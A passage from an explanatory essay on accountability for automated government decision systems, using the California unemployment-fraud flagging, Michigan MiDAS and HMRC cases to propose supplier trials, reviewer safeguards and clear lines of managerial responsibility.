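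An agency that buys a tool from a specialist still needs to test it. California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a supplier's software had marked as possibly fraudulent, and more than half turned out to be legitimate. Ho and colleagues, who recount the case, suggest giving several suppliers small trial contracts and requiring them to prove their results against the agency's existing performance before they can win a larger contract. Agencies could also negotiate refunds for tools that later do much worse than in the trial. The example agency's contract should also include a right to the data behind each decision and a way to pause one type of letter without switching off the whole system.

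Public bodies can't count on suppliers to pay for the harm their automated systems cause. Michigan's MiDAS cost $47 million, and its contractors paid $180,000 in a federal settlement, according to Ho and colleagues. The state settled for $20 million.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker with 4.5 minutes per file could easily end up in this position. If she approves a mistaken rent refusal, the decision carries her name but not that of the manager who set her workload.

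Naming who is responsible still matters, because staff need to know who can act on their objections. Michigan's court record doesn't show which director received Stephen Geskey's warning, and HMRC put no single senior person in charge of its Child Benefit checks. In both cases, a clearly responsible senior official would have given worried staff someone to approach.

Elish's concern applies most to junior reviewers. The case for naming individuals is strongest when they are managers who control the software, the workload and the budget. A US appeal court reasoned similarly in 2019 when it rejected Michigan officials' argument that MiDAS had caused the harm and they had not. State employees had put the system in place, overseen it and enforced its false findings. The same court later held two supervisors immune on other grounds, so naming a responsible official doesn't guarantee compensation.

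An organisation can meet both concerns by holding people responsible only for what they control. The reviewer answers for mistakes she could reasonably have found with the time and evidence she had, so the case record should show how much time that was and what evidence she had. The system's owner answers for known faults in the software, and the chief executive answers for the number of reviewers.

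Reviewers also need a way to refuse responsibility for a review they couldn't do. Their screen could have a third button beside "approve" and "change", marked "not properly reviewed". The agency would treat the decision as unreviewed, and either send it to someone with more time or offer the person affected the safeguards for automated decisions. Some reviewers might use the button to avoid difficult files, so the agency should check a few of those cases at random. If half the team starts using the button after a staff cut, the cause is more likely to be workload than avoidance.

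The head of casework needs a similar power over the staff cut itself. If she thinks 60 reviewers are too few, she should be able to send a written objection to the board, and the chief executive should have to answer it before the cut begins.
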